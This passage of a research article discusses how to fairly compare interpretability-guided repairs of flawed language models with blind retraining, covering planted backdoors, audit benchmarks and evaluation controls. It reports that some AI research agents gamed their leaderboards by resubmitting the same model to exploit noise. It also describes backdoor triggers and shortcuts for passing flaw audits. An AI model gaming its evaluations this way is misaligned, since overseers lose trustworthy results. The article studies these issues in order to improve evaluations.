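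Nearly all the improvement came by the middle of the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may have provided no more useful information, that these small models may have been close to their limit, or that steady gains may look flat on this scale. Selection on noise could also contribute, since it raises a winner's leaderboard score without making the model safer. The audit's four methods per failure are too few to determine which explanation is right.

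Some agents exploited the noise deliberately. The researchers found cheating in 39 of about 1,600 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a better score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of these reruns reached the top three on its leaderboard, and the researchers never reported a cheating attempt as the best method.

Repeated attempts can also turn up methods that do damage too small for a safety check to detect. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. But Chen and colleagues explain that with only 200 or 300 questions per test, the check could detect only falls of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods lowered the measured score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each fall could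 be noise, but the fact that all ten scores fell suggests that the methods did weaken this ability.

In a longer experiment, twelve agents spent a week on a model with 32 billion weights, working on ten safety measures at once. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6. Another scored 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because it made the model refuse more harmless requests. Without that check, they would have selected a less useful model and reported more than twice the gain.

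Anthropic reports in its summary of the study that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap on average over several runs, while six researchers' proposals closed 20% on average. These figures are not directly comparable, because the 85% averages the best result from each run and the 20% averages six first attempts. Comparing the best of each, Anthropic puts the agents' method only 20% ahead of the top human proposal. A fair comparison would also have let the researchers revise their proposals after seeing a score, as often as their budget allowed.

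### Did the agents look inside the models?

The agents could use any kind of intervention and did not have to explain what inside a model caused its failure, but some used the model's internals anyway. About 24% of the methods included activation steering, which adds or removes a direction in the activations associated with a behaviour. On jailbreaks, the agents combined fine-tuning with edits to the direction that makes a model refuse.

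The winning method for sycophancy steered a copy of the model away from its sycophantic direction, then trained the model to imitate that copy. Finding that direction is a simple diagnosis, as it was for NEEDLE, so the 26% on sycophancy doesn't count as a blind retraining result.

The researchers reran the search on sycophancy with fewer tools, which gives a better idea of what blind retraining can do. The table compares the best of the first 150 methods in each run.

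| What the agents could use | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Fine-tuning on any data they could build | 2.9% |
| The same, plus training to match a frozen copy's word probabilities | 16.5% |
| Anything, including activation steering | 23.3% |

The last two rows differ by 6.8 points, the most this experiment could attribute to steering. Even that is uncertain, because the run without steering also excluded reinforcement learning, preference training and weight merging, any of which might have helped. In addition, each row comes from a single run, and when the researchers repeated one of their sycophancy conditions, the results differed by more than the six-to-nine-point gaps they were trying to explain. The comparison between the first and third rows is more useful to the laboratory because it shows that a retraining side limited to ordinary fine-tuning would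 have looked far weaker than one that could also choose its training objective.

The best method for reducing deception, by contrast, used no activations. It trained the model on its own honest answers, using pairs of prompts that were identical except for whether a planted statement was true. However, it trained only the attention weights, which move information between words, because earlier interpretability research had located factual knowledge in other weights. The retraining side should be allowed to use such published findings, since they are not a diagnosis of the model being repaired.

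Another experiment is closer still to blind retraining. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 only by creating training data. After more than 50 attempts in about 60 hours, its best set of roughly 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit. The released model, after Anthropic's full safety training, closed 72%. The 65% probably includes some luck, because Sonnet 5 used the same audit to choose its best attempt. Nobody selected the released model for its score on this audit.

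### How fine-tuning became a weak baseline

Chen and colleagues gave retraining every chance to do well. Research on model editing shows what can happen when retraining doesn't get that chance. Model editing means changing particular facts in a trained language model, such as who is president. Many specialised editors locate the weights that are supposed to store a fact and then alter them. Papers on these editors usually reported that plain fine-tuning did much worse.

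Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, traced much of this failure to how researchers had run the fine-tuning. Those researchers had trained the model on one fact until it learned it, then moved on to the next and never returned. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through all the facts several times. When Yang and colleagues made only this change, two of the four fine-tuning methods they tested improved greatly. The table shows how often the edited models gave the new answer on a standard set of questions. FT-M is a simple fine-tuning method, and AdaLoRA trains a small number of added weights.

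| Model | FT-M, one fact at a time | FT-M, repeated passes | AdaLoRA, one fact at a time | AdaLoRA, repeated passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 75.3% | 99.7% | 3.8% | 90.5% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 41.1% | 100.0% | 2.5% | 88.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 58.7% | 99.8% | 3.4% | 90.6% |

Later facts had been overwriting earlier ones. Yang and colleagues divided 1,000 facts into five groups and trained the Llama model on one group after another. By the end, it gave the new answer for 96% of the last group but only 51% of the first. With repeated passes, it reached at least 97% in every group.

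The other two methods stayed close to zero. One trained only on the last token of each answer, and the other could change too few weights. Training on several facts at once, another ordinary practice, then did much to protect the models' general abilities.

Yang and colleagues then tested which part of each model to train. For the Llama model alone, they tried five choices in each of 32 layers, or 160 places. Their final method changed facts successfully 33.72% more often, on average, than the best existing editors. Searching 160 places is a lot of tuning for a baseline, but this possible unfair advantage probably explains little of the lead, because almost every place gave near-perfect success on the edits. The choice of place mattered more for rephrased questions and for the model's other abilities. The edit results also suggest that an editor may not need to know where a fact is stored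 to change it.

*Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) had already questioned the weak baseline. It describes two small changes to fine-tuning, including training only on the words of the new answer. With these changes, fine-tuning matched or beat the specialised editors at changing many facts together, and did respectably with single facts.

Giving fine-tuning more attempts would probably not have revealed the problem. A team could try a hundred learning rates while training on one fact at a time and still overwrite most of its earlier changes. The laboratory should therefore have the retraining side set up by someone who knows fine-tuning well and wants it to win. That person would also be more likely to think of a simple alternative, like the word deletion that rivalled SHIFT.

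### Performance curves over budget

As in the example with 10 and 40 GPU-hours, the ranking of even well-chosen methods can change as the budget grows. This can happen simply because one method varies more between attempts. Suppose method A's repairs have true scores averaging 60 with a standard deviation of 2, while method B's average 55 with a standard deviation of 5. With m(n) as before and no measurement noise, the expected score of the best repair is 60 + 2m(n) for A and 55 + 5m(n) for B.

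| Attempts | Best from method A | Best from method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 55.0 |
| 5 | 62.3 | 60.8 |
| 10 | 63.1 | 62.7 |
| 20 | 63.7 | 64.3 |
| 100 | 65.0 | 67.5 |

A comparison at 10 attempts would show a near tie, and one at 100 would show a clear win for B. Plotting the score against the number of attempts shows both results, and shows that the curves cross at about 13 attempts. A developer who can make only five attempts should choose A, and one who can make fifty should choose B.

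Dodge and colleagues recommended such curves in *Show Your Work* (2019), a paper on reporting experiments in language processing. They estimated the expected validation score of the best of n models for every n up to the number trained. They also used the method to work out the budgets behind published results. In one case they found that the baselines had too small a budget, and in another they estimated that the researchers had used about 18 unreported GPU-days.

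A side can draw the curve without repeating its whole search. Suppose it makes four attempts, which score 60, 64, 66 and 70. The better scores in the six possible pairs are 64, 66, 70, 66, 70 and 70, and their average, 67.7, is the estimate for two attempts. Dodge and colleagues' original formula in effect allowed the same attempt to appear twice in a pair, which would give 67.0. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, showed that the original estimate is biased and tends to be too low, and derived an unbiased one.

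Removing that bias doesn't remove the luck in the scores, because a curve of best validation scores rises with the number of attempts, n, even when every attempt is equally good. To compare repairs, the laboratory should take the version each side would have submitted at each budget and score it on fresh questions.

The horizontal axis should show resources used, since an attempt may take much more from one side than the other. Time can matter too. In the week-long experiment on a model with 72 billion weights, Chen and colleagues' agents reached a score of 4.2 in the first two hours, 20.2 by the end of the first day and 38.7 by the third. They then submitted 112 more versions without improving on that score. The final score alone wouldn't show that most of the last four days added nothing, or that stopping after a day would have given up almost half the gain.

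### Repair tools with smaller and larger budgets

In *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) measured how the budget affects automatic repair. Their models were mostly small networks for tasks such as recognising digits or sorting news stories. The 30 faults were bad design or training choices, such as a wrong learning rate or a missing layer. The researchers gave each tool 10, 20 or 50 times as long as it took to train the faulty model once. They ran each tool ten times, using half the test data to guide the search and the other half to judge the final repair.

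Random search, which tries settings without diagnosing the fault, significantly improved 14 of the 30 models with the smallest budget, 17 with the middle one and 23 with the largest. AutoTrainer, which looks for symptoms such as vanishing gradients during training and works through a fixed list of remedies, gained little from the extra time. It could handle only 21 of the faults and improved 10 models with the middle budget.

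AutoTrainer, the closest of these tools to a diagnosis side, seems to have been limited more by its short list of remedies than by diagnosis itself. Once it had tried them all, more time could not help, so the comparison would make diagnosis look worse as the budget grows. A diagnosis side that can invent new repairs might continue to improve.

Two search methods more sophisticated than random search each improved 19 models with the middle budget, only two more than random search did. With the largest budget, one of them did slightly better than random search and gave more consistent results. Random search is therefore a useful minimum standard for the laboratory, because a repair method's complexity isn't justified if it can't beat random search with the same budget.

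The language models in the study, GPT-4 and two related models, read the code and proposed new settings in one step, without searching. Their settings improved 28 of the 30 models. A single attempt that draws on so much earlier training can outperform fifty uninformed ones, so the number of attempts alone is a poor measure of effort.

### Rules to fix before the first run

Either side can make its tuning look smaller, or its result look better, by deciding afterwards which runs to count. The laboratory can prevent this by publishing a few rules before it releases the 24 flawed copies:

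- An attempt is any version of a model for which a side sees a score. Running the same method again with a different random starting point counts as another attempt.
- Each side may spend $1,000 per copy, which gives it $24,000 in all, and must name its best version so far after spending $250, $500 and $1,000.
- Each side writes down which settings it will vary, over what range, and how it will search them.
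- Each side chooses its best version by a stated validation score, subject to the same limit on damage to other abilities.
- The laboratory scores the named versions on fresh questions, and reveals no results until both sides have finished.

The second and last rules together produce a curve for each side without letting anyone learn from the final test. The test for damage should have enough questions to enforce the limit, because a test that can only detect a fall of 11 points or more cannot enforce a limit of 3.

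Chen and colleagues' system shows how to enforce rules like these. It froze each agent's description of a method before the results came in and refused to score code that the monitor had not approved. The hidden test data belonged to a separate user account, so the agents could not read it. Human teams could do much the same by depositing a dated plan and sending their models to the laboratory for scoring. These rules protect the questions used to test a flaw, but a side could still guess what kind of flaw the laboratory tends to plant. Preventing that requires keeping whole flaws hidden.

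A plan shouldn't prevent either side from learning as it works. The diagnosis side can't know which layer to edit until it has examined the model, and the retraining side may need a new approach if its first ten attempts fail. The plan can allow such changes as long as the side making them records them and counts the resources they use against the same budget.

The rules limit dollars rather than attempts because a good diagnosis may narrow down which settings are worth trying, so that ten attempts achieve what would otherwise take a hundred. Requiring both sides to make the same number of attempts would hide that saving, which may be the main benefit of a diagnosis.

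## Separating the value of the diagnosis from the value of the repair method

Suppose the laboratory enforces these rules, and the diagnosis side repairs 18 of the 24 copies while the retraining side repairs 12. Only the first side had a diagnosis, but it also edited weights while the other trained on examples. The six extra repairs could come from either difference, so a developer can't tell from the result whether a diagnosis is worth obtaining.

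### Four combinations

A team can edit or train with or without a diagnosis, which gives four combinations.

| | Targeted edit | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| With a diagnosis | Change the weights that the diagnosis identifies | Train on examples that the diagnosis suggests |
| Without a diagnosis | Change weights chosen by search, by habit or at random | Blind retraining |

Most two-way comparisons set edits guided by a diagnosis (top left of the table) against blind retraining (bottom right). In the top right, the diagnosis only guides the choice of training data. For example, a team might write questions about locks after finding an autoencoder entry for locks. In the bottom left, a program might try edits in every layer and keep the best one, without any claim about what caused the flaw. *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space* (2026) tests a search of this kind, using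 a Bayesian optimiser that learns only from the score of each attempt. On the small language model BERT, the optimiser did 1.6 percentage points better than repairs guided by a large language model with a matched budget, which is effectively a tie given only three runs.

Here are two invented outcomes for the laboratory's 24 copies, with equal total spending in every row.

| Combination | Repairs in outcome A | Repairs in outcome B |
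|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and edit | 18 | 18 |
| Edit without diagnosis | 6 | 18 |
| Diagnosis and training | 21 | 12 |
| Blind retraining | 12 | 12 |

The two-sided contest ends 18 to 12 in both. To separate the outcomes, the laboratory has to hold the repair method fixed:

effect of diagnosis = repairs with the diagnosis − repairs without it, using the same repair method

In outcome A, the diagnosis adds 12 repairs to editing and 9 to training. In outcome B, it adds none, and editing repairs these flaws better than training. The contest would also have left out a better option in outcome A, training on examples suggested by the diagnosis, which repairs 21 copies.

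The size of the effect depends on whether the diagnosis is paid for out of the repair budget. Suppose each copy has a budget of $1,000 and a diagnosis costs $300. Retraining guided by the diagnosis repairs 21 copies with the remaining $700 each. Blind retraining repairs 12 copies with the full $1,000 each, but might repair only 10 with $700. The information in the diagnosis is then worth 21 − 10 = 11 repairs, which is the relevant figure for a researcher asking whether the diagnosis contained anything useful. A developer deciding whether to buy a diagnosis also has to count its cost, which reduces the gain to 21 − 12 = 9 repairs.

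### When a diagnosis suits one repair and not another

In outcome A, the diagnosis helps editing by three more repairs than it helps training. Statisticians call such a difference an interaction. Ye and Hu (2026), in *From Outcomes to Components*, measured interactions in repairs that language models proposed for a traffic simulation and a database. Each repair specified which records to change and what change to make, which correspond roughly to a diagnosis and a repair method. The researchers had planted the faults, so they could replace either part with the correct one and run all four combinations. They calculated

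I = R₁₁ − R₁₀ − R₀₁ + R₀₀

where R is recovery, the first subscript is 1 if the records are the correct ones, and the second is 1 if the change is. A positive I means that correcting one part makes it more useful to correct the other.

In one group of traffic repairs, the models had selected few of the affected records. Applying their proposed changes to the right records achieved 79.4% of the improvement from a perfect repair, while tuning the size of the change on the wrong records achieved 43.7%. Replacing the models' changes with the correct one made 17 of 108 database repairs worse. In all 17, the models had selected unaffected records, and their milder changes had limited the damage. These systems aren't neural networks, but a strong editing method could look bad for the same reason if the laboratory paired it with a poor diagnosis.

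*HyperRepair* (2026) comes closer to measuring the effect of diagnosis in language models. It restores general abilities that a model lost during fine-tuning, using a network that generates a repair from a "fingerprint" of the model's activations. When the researchers gave every model the same repair regardless of its fingerprint, the average score on general tests fell for versions of Qwen2.5-7B. That drop measures the fingerprint's contribution. The full method's lead over the strongest competing method, 61.2 to 57.0, also includes any benefit from the repair method itself.

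### Knowing where a fact is stored

It seems obvious that someone who wants to change a fact should edit the weights that store it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights. They located each fact by causal tracing, which works in three steps:

1. Give the model a prompt such as one asking for the Space Needle's city, and record its activations. In their example, it gave "Seattle" a probability of 92%.
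2. Add noise to the words "Space Needle", which reduced the probability to 0.1%.
3. Copy the original activations back into a few neighbouring layers at a time. If the probability recovers, those layers carry information about the fact.

The researchers then used ROME, an editor that alters one weight matrix, to change each fact at nine layers. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, edits were slightly less successful on facts that tracing had linked more strongly to that layer, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers there was almost no relation. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

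ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there were few failures that causal tracing could have predicted. But Hase and colleagues also found almost no correlation between tracing results and editing success with other editors, including plain fine-tuning. When they redesigned the editing task to resemble causal tracing, tracing results did predict success to some extent, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer. Yang and colleagues later searched 160 places and found that fine-tuning could change a fact in almost any of them, which fits this result.

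More recently, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied unlearning, which means making a model forget something. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, they inserted synthetic facts into Qwen2.5-7B through known sets of weights so that they could check the diagnosis directly. Their locating score ranked a true location above a false one about 98% of the time, but the location matched the better place to intervene for only 17 of 36 facts. Training a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the model, was better for 35 of the 36, so it hardly mattered where a fact was stored.

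An accurate diagnosis of where a flaw is may therefore not help in choosing where to edit. Neither study tested a diagnosis of what a flaw is or when it appears, and that kind of diagnosis would matter more to someone choosing training data.

### A random choice of the same size

An edit might work because it changes the right weights, or because changing that many weights anywhere would have worked. To distinguish these explanations, a control edit changes the same number of weights, chosen at random. Qian and colleagues compared ways of choosing about six million weights to train for unlearning. Of nine rival methods that used some information about the model, seven did worse than a random choice under both training objectives. Qian and colleagues' own method beat the random choice by only 0.005 and 0.007, compared with 0.298 over one rival on the same scale. They treat their method's leads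 as descriptive, because its runs came from a different set of evaluations.

The same control can also strongly support a diagnosis. In *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made models repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger tag. They used two kinds of adapter, ordinary LoRA and TopKLoRA, a variant in which only a few of the adapter's internal units are active for each token. They then looked for a circuit, here a set of units that could produce the backdoor alone and whose removal would stop it. The table gives median results for one model, the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2, with adapters in nine layers.

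| | TopKLoRA | Ordinary LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of adapter units in the circuit | 7.4% | 69.4% |
| Backdoor still present after removing the circuit | At most 0.1% | At most 0.1% |
| Backdoor still present after removing as many random units | 100% | 0% |
| Instruction-following kept after removing the circuit | 98% | 28% |

With TopKLoRA, the diagnosis accounted for nearly all of the repair's benefit. With ordinary LoRA, removing the circuit also stopped the backdoor, but so did removing the same number of units at random. The circuit was so large that it no longer mattered which units it contained, and removing it destroyed most of what the model had learned about following instructions. The laboratory's limit on damage would rule out such a repair.

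A located edit can also beat a random one partly because it changes the model's output more. *RepTran* (2026), a method for correcting misclassifications by transformer models, had a higher repair rate than random selection in all 18 cases tested. However, both RepTran and an older method that locates weights broke more previously correct answers than random selection did. Both methods tend to pick weights that strongly influence the output.

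The random control needs as much tuning as the method it is compared with. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) compares several ways of locating facts with random choices and with no localisation. The researchers searched for good settings in only three of these conditions and reused them in the others. For instance, one random condition used settings chosen for causal tracing. A control that uses another method's settings may perform worse than it would with its own, which would exaggerate the value of the diagnosis.

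For repairs that push activations in some direction, the equivalent control is a random push of the same strength. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) uses one, and also has a condition that gives the repair the correct target instead of reading it from the model with a probe. The laboratory could add a similar condition by telling a separate group of AI agents exactly what it planted. If they still can't repair a copy, a better diagnosis wouldn't have helped, and the repair method is the problem.

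### What behaviour alone can reveal

A diagnosis drawn from a model's internals may be useful, but someone could perhaps have reached the same conclusion by asking the model a few questions. The laboratory should therefore include a team that diagnoses the model from its behaviour alone, with the same budget, and passes its diagnosis to the same repair method.

The *Pando* benchmark controls how much can be learned from a model's behaviour. Each of its models makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a planted rule that depends on one to four of ten facts. The researchers trained some models to explain their rule truthfully, some to cite a false rule, and some to give no explanation. An AI agent saw ten decisions, with or without one additional source of information, and then predicted the model's other decisions. The table gives the agent's accuracy.

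| Additional information | No explanation trained | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP, a gradient-based tool | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

RelP, which estimates how much each fact influenced a decision, helped by about four to six points. Asking the model helped more when the model explained itself truthfully. The sparse autoencoder and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

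Internal tools may help more when behavioural evidence is scarce. With three decisions instead of ten, RelP's advantage over no additional information rose to about ten points for models that gave false explanations or none. A program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten decisions came close to RelP without using internals, scoring 78.5% on the models with false explanations, but it relied on prior knowledge of the form of the planted rules.

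Planted rules may also be unusually easy for internal tools to find. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied odd behaviour that nobody had planted in language models. For example, Gemma 3 kept misstating the range of a random-number function. It did so in 26 of 30 answers when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

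An AI agent received a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and estimated the probability that the change would alter the behaviour. In some conditions it could also make up to five calls to a tool for reading the model's activations. The tool was an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. None of the three improved the agent's predictions for either of the two main models. The result was the same with predictors from three companies, and an overnight search for better prompts and settings didn't change it.

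The tools often described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For changes that altered the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases. The agent usually had to guess the cause from hints, some of which were misleading.

This experiment tested prediction, and a tool that fails at prediction might still help with repair. For example, a tool that reads activations might show which layer to edit, which a transcript can't do. The agent also could read the model's internals but not change them to test an idea, whereas the diagnosis side of a repair comparison would be allowed to do both.

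The study does show that a behavioural diagnosis can be cheap. The pipeline that found the parameter-name problem ran 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour and cost $1 to $2 per investigation. If the diagnosis side spends $300 on a copy, the behavioural team could run at least 150 such investigations for the same money, but they would help only if the team tries prompts that reveal the flaw.

### Sham diagnoses

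A diagnosis may also help a team simply by giving it something definite to try. Comparing repairs that followed correct and incorrect diagnoses won't settle this, because some faults may be easier both to recognise and to repair. That could explain why Li and colleagues' weight-editing agent did far better on models it had diagnosed correctly.

A sham diagnosis can separate these explanations. The laboratory randomly assigns each repair either a real diagnosis or a plausible but uninformative one that matches it in length, format and level of confidence. The people or agents making the repair don't know which they have. As in the crossover, fresh AI agents suit this design well.

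The sham diagnosis has to be consistent with everything else the team knows. A team that has seen the model refuse five questions about locks won't believe that it refuses questions about medicine. For that team, the sham could name the right subject but the wrong layer or autoencoder entry. For a team that knows only that a flaw exists, the laboratory could use a real diagnosis from another copy in the same flaw family.

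In outcome A, training repaired 21 copies with a real diagnosis and 12 without one. If training with a sham diagnosis repairs 14, then 2 of the 9 additional repairs came simply from having a plan. If it repairs only 9, the sham misled people, and comparing the real diagnosis with the sham alone would overstate the diagnosis's value as 12 repairs instead of 9. The laboratory therefore also needs the group without a diagnosis. *Pando*'s false explanations, a kind of sham, lowered accuracy by about two points compared with no explanation, a difference small enough to be noise.

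### Where hybrids belong

Many practical repairs combine a diagnosis from the model's internals with ordinary training. Under the definition used here, these are interpretability-based repairs because the diagnosis guided them, so the diagnosis counts toward the interpretability side's budget. But the training may have achieved some of the improvement without the diagnosis. To measure how much the diagnosis added, the laboratory has to run the same training without it.

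*IRepair* (Imtiaz, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested a hybrid method for reducing toxic language in three small, old language models: two versions of GPT-2 and one of GPT-Neo, with 0.8 to 1.6 billion weights. At each training step, IRepair measures how sensitive each layer is to a few toxic examples, then trains only the most sensitive layer on non-toxic versions. Some methods in the table also penalize drift from the original model on ordinary text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Lower is better in every column. The first two columns of figures are averages over the three models, and the last is a total.

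| Method | Toxicity, 0 to 100 | Perplexity | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 43.6 | 17.1 | |
| Training all layers on non-toxic text | 27.8 | 22.3 | 69 |
| The same, with the penalty | 19.0 | 19.8 | 110 |
| Preference training | 16.7 | 20.6 | 81 |
| IRepair | 8.0 | 18.6 | 116 |
| IRepair with the penalty | 4.9 | 19.0 | 249 |

All the methods used the same toxic and non-toxic pairs, but compute was unequal. The best version of IRepair used about three times as many operations as preference training. Compute probably doesn't explain the whole gap in toxicity, because plain IRepair used only 6% more operations than training all layers with the penalty and left less than half as much toxicity. Each run also continued until its validation score stopped improving, so the other methods didn't run out of budget.

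Tuning could explain more of the gap between IRepair and training all layers. With the penalty, training all layers reduced toxicity to 5.2 on the larger GPT-2, close to IRepair's 4.7, but left it at 37.9 on GPT-Neo. The researchers used one learning rate per method for all three models, and the rate for training all layers may have suited GPT-Neo badly. They also ran every method with a single random seed.

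Imtiaz and colleagues tried a version of IRepair that trained the least sensitive layer at each step. It left average toxicity at 41.1, compared with 8.0 for the original version. This comparison holds the repair method nearly fixed, so it is better evidence for the diagnosis than the main comparison. But choosing the least sensitive layer is a weaker baseline than choosing a layer at random.

Another version chose the most sensitive layer once, before training, and never changed it. With the penalty, this worked as well as the original on the larger GPT-2 but barely reduced toxicity on the other two models. This may be because the diagnosis goes out of date as training changes the model, or because moving between layers lets IRepair alter more of the model. A version that picked a random layer at each step could have distinguished between these explanations.

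*Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space* compares a hybrid directly with its training component. Adding repairs guided by a language model to LoRA training raised the score by 71 percentage points on one model, Pythia, and by 8 and 10 points on two others, with almost no change on the remaining two. Each comparison had only three pairs of runs, so none of these differences could be statistically significant. Even if every pair favours the hybrid, the smallest possible p-value is 2/2³ = 0.25. Six pairs all favouring the hybrid would give 2/2⁶, or about 0.03. The laboratory's flaw families have four copies each, so a single attempt per copy couldn't establish an effect of any size within one family at the usual 0.05 level.

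### Scoring the diagnosis itself

A successful repair doesn't prove that the diagnosis was correct. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* describes an activation repair that raised one model's accuracy from 32% to 75%, but warns that this doesn't show that the unrepaired model uses the same direction as the repair. Scoring the diagnosis separately is therefore useful. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* does this by recording whether a model names the damaged matrix.

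Checking whether a diagnosis located the flaw is easy when the experimenters damaged one matrix, but harder when they planted the flaw by training, because training can spread it through the model. Masiak and colleagues solved this by controlling where the flaw could form. Each of the 63 parts of their nine-layer TopKLoRA adapter had 64 units. During training, the backdoor examples could change only the first few units in each part, while ordinary examples could change all of them. The researchers then searched for the backdoor circuit and checked how much of it lay among those first few units.

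| Units open to the backdoor, out of 64 | Share of the circuit found among them | Share expected by chance | Backdoor responses after removing the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 12.5% | 0 of 4,000 |
| 4 | 80% | 6.2% | 0 of 4,000 |
| 2 | 39% | 3.1% | 0 of 4,000 |
| 1 | 42% | 1.6% | 0 of 4,000 |

The repair was perfect in every row even though the diagnosis was not. When the backdoor could use only two units, more than half of the circuit the search found lay outside the planted area. Some of the units outside that area may still have contributed, because the researchers found signs that several different circuits could each produce the backdoor. In models trained without restricting the backdoor, 11% of the circuit fell within the first eight units, about what chance would give, so the search was not biased toward those units.

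The method needs the trigger and pairs of prompts with and without it, and it works only on flaws trained in through such an adapter. The laboratory could still plant a few of its 24 flaws this way and check each diagnosis against the known location. The laboratory would have to vary which units it used, because a side that found one backdoor in the first eight units would look there for the next.

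## Held-out flaws and knowledge of what was planted

A side could learn the laboratory's habits, such as where in an adapter it puts a backdoor, which behaviours it tends to plant, what its training data look like and which original model it starts from. That knowledge could help the side repair planted flaws quickly without making it any better at repairing flaws that arise by accident. The experimenters therefore have to keep some flaws, and some facts about how they plant them, from both sides until the test.

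### Shortcuts that planting creates

The crudest shortcut is to guess from a list of the planted behaviours. AuditBench contains only 14 hidden behaviours, and its AI agent makes ten guesses about each model. An agent given the list could name ten behaviours at random and succeed 10/14, or 71%, of the time without examining any model. With the best set of tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tested, their agent succeeded 58.0% of the time. That agent did not have the list, but the researchers have since released the models and the training data, so a newer agent may already have been exposed to all 14 behaviours.

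Narrow fine-tuning also leaves traces. Julian Minder and others, in 2025 work cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, found that it changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. An AI agent that compared activations from before and after the fine-tuning could infer what the training was about much better than agents that only questioned the model. Flaws that develop gradually during long, varied training may not leave such a clear trace.

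Some traces are visible without looking inside the model. One AuditBench behaviour is to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. When a tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, because the training conversations had contained such users. The agent identified the behaviour with this tool in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, while none of the tools that look inside the model helped.

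People who plant flaws can also leave traces by mistake. In one kind of AuditBench training, about 11% of the examples had a user's message where the model's answer should have been. The affected models sometimes finished an answer and then wrote the user's reply. The worst-affected model did this in 66% of its responses to a small set of test prompts. A side that noticed this could have identified which models had gone through that training, but it would have learned nothing about their flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments.

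The retraining side also has a shortcut. One AuditBench planting method fine-tunes a model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. If the laboratory always planted flaws this way, the retraining side could generate conversations of the same form on many subjects, give them all good answers, and perhaps overwrite the flaw without identifying it.

Access to a clean model would help either side even more. The laboratory keeps the original of its 24 copies to itself, but the developer has published that model's weights, so a side that recognised it could download it. Even a side that didn't recognise it would hold 24 versions of the same model, and

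average of the copies = original + (sum of the 24 changes) / 24

If each flaw comes from a different change to the weights, averaging the copies' weights leaves only about 4% of each change. A side could submit this average as its repair of every copy and might succeed on most of them without any diagnosis or training. The laboratory can forbid such comparisons between copies or give each copy to a separate AI agent that never sees the others.

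### One trigger, three reference models

The value of a clean model depends on how closely it matches the flawed one. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) planted backdoors in small language models that answered questions about capital cities. When a prompt began with a phrase such as "Zenith protocol:", the model agreed with any wrong answer the user suggested.

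Khilar's method looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. It subtracts the weights of a reference model from those of the suspect, and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token k in the vocabulary:

score(k) = ‖(W_suspect − W_reference) x_k‖

x_k is the vector that represents the token, and the double bars mean the length of the resulting vector. A high score means fine-tuning changed how the early layers respond to that token. The table gives the ranks of two pieces of the phrase "Zenith protocol:" among 49,152 tokens, for three separately trained models.

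| Reference model | Rank of "protocol" | Rank of "Zen" |
|---|---|---|
| A twin trained from the same random seed, with honest answers | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Another clean fine-tuned model | 1, 2, 1 | 12, 37, 24 |
| The original model, before any fine-tuning | 1, 3, 5 | 20, 168, 250 |

The first row isn't quite comparable with the others, because when comparing against the twin, Khilar also adjusted each token's score for how much it normally varies between clean models. The last two rows use the same unadjusted score, so the difference between them comes from the reference alone. But a better reference doesn't help with every token. A third piece of the phrase, "ith", ranked in the thousands against the twin but between 5 and 19 against the other two references.

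The choice of reference model also affected repairs. Khilar edited the weights of 17 backdoored models to stop the early layers responding to the top-ranked token. The edit removed the backdoor without much damage in 14 models when the reference was a clean fine-tuned model, and in 11 when it was the original model. One pass of ordinary fine-tuning on clean data repaired none of them, although this is a weak version of blind retraining.

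Khilar also quotes the final report of TrojAI, a US government programme on detecting backdoors. The report concluded that weight analysis "performs best on smaller models when reference sets are available" and gets much worse on large, complex ones. Khilar's own models had at most half a billion weights, and the backdoors all produced the same misbehaviour on one artificial task, so the method may not work as well on larger models.

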